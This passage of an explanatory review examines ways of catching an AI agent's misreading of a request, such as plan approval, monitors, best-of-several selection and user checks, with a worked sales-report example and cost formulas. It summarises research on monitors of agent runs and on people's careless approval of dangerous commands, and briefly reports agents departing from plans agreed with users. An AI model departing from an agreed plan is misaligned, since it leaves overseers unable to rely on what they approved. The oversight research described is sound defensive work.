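| Guidance from a person when the agent asked | 45.0%, 25.9 minutes | 58.3%, 39.6 minutes |
| Both a plan and guidance | 50.0%, 22.4 minutes | 61.7%, 35.4 minutes |

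Test results from outside the agent more than doubled the pass rate. Extra attempts explain only a small part of the increase. When the agents made three separate attempts without feedback, Codex passed at least once on 20% of tasks and Claude Code on 25%.

The tests could have corrected misreadings, because they contained someone else's understanding of the requirements. But they also exposed ordinary bugs, and the study doesn't separate these from misreadings. The requirement documents were explicit, so misreadings were probably uncommon. When Feng and colleagues read 50 failed runs, they mostly found agents repeating failed fixes, misdiagnosing problems with the environment and breaking features that had worked.

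### Approving a plan

The difference in pass rates is too small to show that a human plan works better than test feedback, as Feng and colleagues claim. With 20 tasks and three runs of each, the difference is about one run for Codex and two for Claude Code. Human plans reduced running time by a much larger margin, but that doesn't count the time people spent writing them.

People in this experiment wrote the plans themselves rather than approving an agent's plan. Someone who writes "Q3 = August to October" has already prevented the misreading, while someone reviewing a plan with "Q3 = July to September" still has to notice the error. As *RealCLI* (2026) points out, LongCLI-Bench also scores only the outcome of each task, so it can't show whether a plan or a piece of guidance corrected a misunderstanding.

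*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how people handle plans that an agent wrote. Its 248 participants worked with a GPT-3.5 agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Three of the six plans had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, and others had to accept it. Within each group, only some could correct the agent as it carried out the plan.

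Taking part helped people fix flawed plans and mistakes in execution. It did not make them better at judging when to trust the agent, and He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled them. In some tasks, people's edits made the plan worse. Some of the flaws were technical, such as putting two actions in a step that could hold only one, so the trial doesn't measure how well people spot a misread request. The agent is now old, but people would probably also struggle to judge plausible plans from newer agents.

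Users of coding agents seem to read plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for permission to run a command. The 39% figure doesn't show how many of the rejected plans contained a misreading, since a user may also reject a plan because they want a different design.

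Reviewing plans can also take a lot of time. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of problems people reported after delegating work to agents, quotes a user who spent a long time on a plan because the agent kept adding unnecessary parts, such as a new email service when one already existed.

An agent may still depart from an approved plan. In the same study, 11.5% of reports described an agent departing from the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed with the user. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes training a second agent to watch for such departures and correct them during the run. That would not help the sales agent, because it followed its plan exactly.

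Plan approval suits the sales report well, because the misreading is in the first line of the plan. If the agent listed its assumptions separately at the top, the director could check them in seconds. But if the dates were in the middle of three pages about database queries, the director might approve the plan without understanding it, as Lillich did with his Twitch project.

### Rereading the request

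An agent can reread the original request at milestones, such as after finishing the query and before writing the summary. Zhang and colleagues ran a related test on 100 tasks in simulated services such as food delivery and travel booking. When the user changed the request partway through and never restated the final version, the agent's partial score was 0.103 lower than when it received the final request directly. When the user restated the final version at the end, the gap disappeared. The share of tasks the agent fully completed did not change in either case.

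In this test, the user supplied a correct restatement. An agent that rereads an old message has to interpret it again, and may interpret it the same way.

Rereading probably matters less when the request has stayed the same. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave a model the final request at the start, then filled the conversation with messages confirming that nothing had changed. The model scored 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for an equally long conversation in which the request did change. Length alone therefore did little harm. But the experiment used conversations, and in a long run with tools the harness may summarise the request or remove it from the context. The agent would then need a stored copy of the user's exact words.

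### Review by a fresh model

A model that did not do the work has no earlier answer to bias its check, but it needs the user's request. Zhao and colleagues measured how much the request matters, using a monitor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took 2,659 opening segments from 300 failed and 300 successful terminal runs, and the monitor judged whether the run had already passed lock-in by the end of each segment. In one condition it received only the name of the task, and in the other it also received the core requirements.

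| Cause of the failure | Share detected with the task name | Share detected with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected requirement | 3% | 22% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Capability gap | 12% | 30% |
| Environment problem | 38% | 42% |
| All causes | 18.2% | 28.8% |

Giving the monitor the requirements helped most, in relative terms, when the agent had neglected one of them. It made little difference for environment problems, which show up in the agent's behaviour. Only that information changed between the conditions, so this is good evidence that a reviewer should have the original request. Even with the full list, the monitor missed almost four in five neglected requirements.

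About 82% of the monitor's warnings were correct, but they came late. It flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in, the point at which a run becomes unrecoverable, and its median warning time was zero. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it confirms failures more than it anticipates them. However, they had asked it whether lock-in had already happened, so even a perfect monitor would have given no advance warning. A monitor that checked for a misreading of the request instead might give earlier warnings.

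This monitor also read the agent's reasoning, which can lead a reviewer to adopt the agent's false premise, as in the cybersecurity incidents. A more independent reviewer would receive the request and the finished work without the agent's explanation. Better still, it could write down its own reading of the request before opening the work, then check the work against that reading.

In the sales report example, a reviewer can be independent of the agent and still make the same mistake. Suppose three in ten fresh models would read "third quarter" as a fiscal quarter. A reviewer that knew only the request would then object about 30% of the time. Otherwise, it would approve the wrong months for the same reason the agent chose them. Giving the reviewer the company's financial calendar would help more than using a stronger model.

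### Choosing among several runs

A reviewer can also choose the best of several attempts. Rahman and colleagues used Scout, their small model for finding mistakes, to pick one attempt for each task. The table compares Scout's choices with a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 on the terminal and software tasks, and with the average attempt on the biology tasks.

| Tasks | Runs to choose from | Single attempt | Scout's choice |
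|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench | About 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| Biology | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is substantial, although with 89 tasks it means seven or eight extra successes. On SWE-bench, Scout's choices beat the best single agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, by only 1.2 points; that model solved 76.8% alone. A larger model doesn't always select better. When Gemini 3 Flash chose among the terminal runs, the success rate was 80.9%, slightly below that of a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6.

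Choosing among several runs cannot help if they all share the misreading, and it may not help even when one run is right. If four of five sales agents wrote reports on calendar quarters and one correctly used fiscal quarters, a selector without the company's calendar would have no reason to prefer the correct one.

Choosing the majority answer would be worse than running one agent. If each run has a 30% chance of using fiscal quarters, the chance that at least three of five do so is only 16%. But the chance that the five runs disagree is

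1 − 0.7⁵ − 0.3⁵ ≈ 83%.

Disagreement between runs is useful here because it reveals that the request is ambiguous, which a single run would not. The agents don't need to finish their reports to reveal this. If all five wrote their plans by step 2, the two sets of dates would be visible after 10 steps in total, whereas five complete runs would take 200. Somebody would still have to ask the director which set was right.

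### Showing the work to the user

The director may notice the misreading on opening the finished report and seeing charts labelled July, August and September. A demonstration is more likely to reveal it if the agent starts with those months rather than with the 5% rise in sales. By then, however, the agent has built everything on the wrong dates.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checking only at the end of a task with also checking during it. The 48 participants supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the researchers planted errors in them, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item.

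The researchers placed the intermediate checks to minimize the expected total time, which they modeled from the agent's accuracy at each step and the time needed to confirm a result, find an error and redo the work. With these checks, participants took 229 seconds on average to get a task right, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end.

Almost all of the benefit came from early errors.

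| Where the error occurred | Effect of intermediate checks on total time |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Participants spent more time on confirmations in total, but they saved even more time on finding errors and redoing work. Each confirmation was 38% shorter because participants had only the latest steps to consider. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

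The 13.5% saving would be smaller in ordinary use. Every pair of trials in that comparison contained an error, but the accuracy rates used to place the checks imply that about a third of runs would have none, and in those runs an extra check only adds time.

The planted errors were also mistakes in carrying out a clear goal, and participants could recognise them from the screen. Misreadings may be harder to see. Zhou and colleagues also assume in their model that once a user approves a step, everything before it is correct. If the director approved the sales agent's plan without noticing the dates, the model would treat the misreading as verified and search only later steps for errors.

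### Where a check pays

For a single check, a simpler rule is enough. The check is worth making when

p × c × W > K,

where p is the probability that the run contains an undetected misreading, c is the chance that the check catches it, W is the work saved by catching it then, and K is the cost of the check.

Suppose the sales agent misreads one in five requests like the director's. Redoing a finished report takes 30 minutes of people's time, and correcting the record takes another 240 if the wrong report reaches the board. At step 4, the agent could send the director its dates, which would take 2 minutes and expose the misreading 90% of the time. At step 40, it could present the finished report, which would take 10 minutes and expose the misreading 60% of the time.

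| Check | p | c | W (minutes) | Expected saving (minutes) | Cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 only | 0.20 | 0.9 | 270 | 48.6 | 2 |
| Step 40 only | 0.20 | 0.6 | 240 | 28.8 | 10 |
| Step 40, after a check at step 4 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 240 | 2.9 | 10 |

Catching the misreading at step 4 prevents both the rework and the trouble with the board. A check at step 40 can only keep the wrong report from spreading, because the agent already has to redo it.

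Either check is worthwhile alone, but if the director has already confirmed the dates, the final check takes more time than it can be expected to save by catching misreadings. It may still be worth making for other reasons, such as finding out that the report leaves out the Asian sales. If the director is certain to review the finished report, the expected saving from the early check falls from 48.6 minutes to about 23, still far more than the 2 minutes it takes.

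Stopping to ask a question can also delay the work. If the director is in a meeting for three hours, an agent that stops at step 4 and waits for an answer delivers the report three hours late. It could avoid part of the delay by sending its question as soon as it has written the plan at step 2 and continuing with steps 3 to 5, which don't depend on the answer.

### False alarms and careless approval

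An automatic reviewer costs almost nothing to run, but its false alarms have a price. If f is the chance that it objects to a correct reading and F is the cost of each such objection, the rule becomes

p × c × W > K + (1 − p) × f × F.

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-5.5 flagged about 82% of flawed software runs and 55% of sound ones. If a reviewer with those rates checked 100 sales reports, 20 of which contained a misreading, it would raise 16 correct warnings and 44 false ones, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be right.

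Whether that is acceptable depends on what a warning triggers. If each warning sends the director a two-minute question, the false alarms take an average of 0.9 minutes per report. If each warning makes the agent redo 30 minutes of work, they take 13.2 minutes. A weak reviewer can therefore be useful for deciding when to ask a question, even if it is too unreliable to decide when to restart.

People may stop reading an agent's questions if it asks too many. In an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

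Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A dangerous command also differs from a misread request, because a classifier can recognise the command without any information about what the user meant. Still, the experiment suggests how low c can fall. If the director caught the wrong dates only 5% of the time, the check at step 4 would take 2 minutes and save 2.7, so it would barely be worth making.

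The agent can make careless approval harder by asking an open question instead of asking for approval. A director in a hurry might approve "Q3 = 1 July to 30 September" without reading it, but would have to think about the dates to answer "Which three months should the third quarter cover?"
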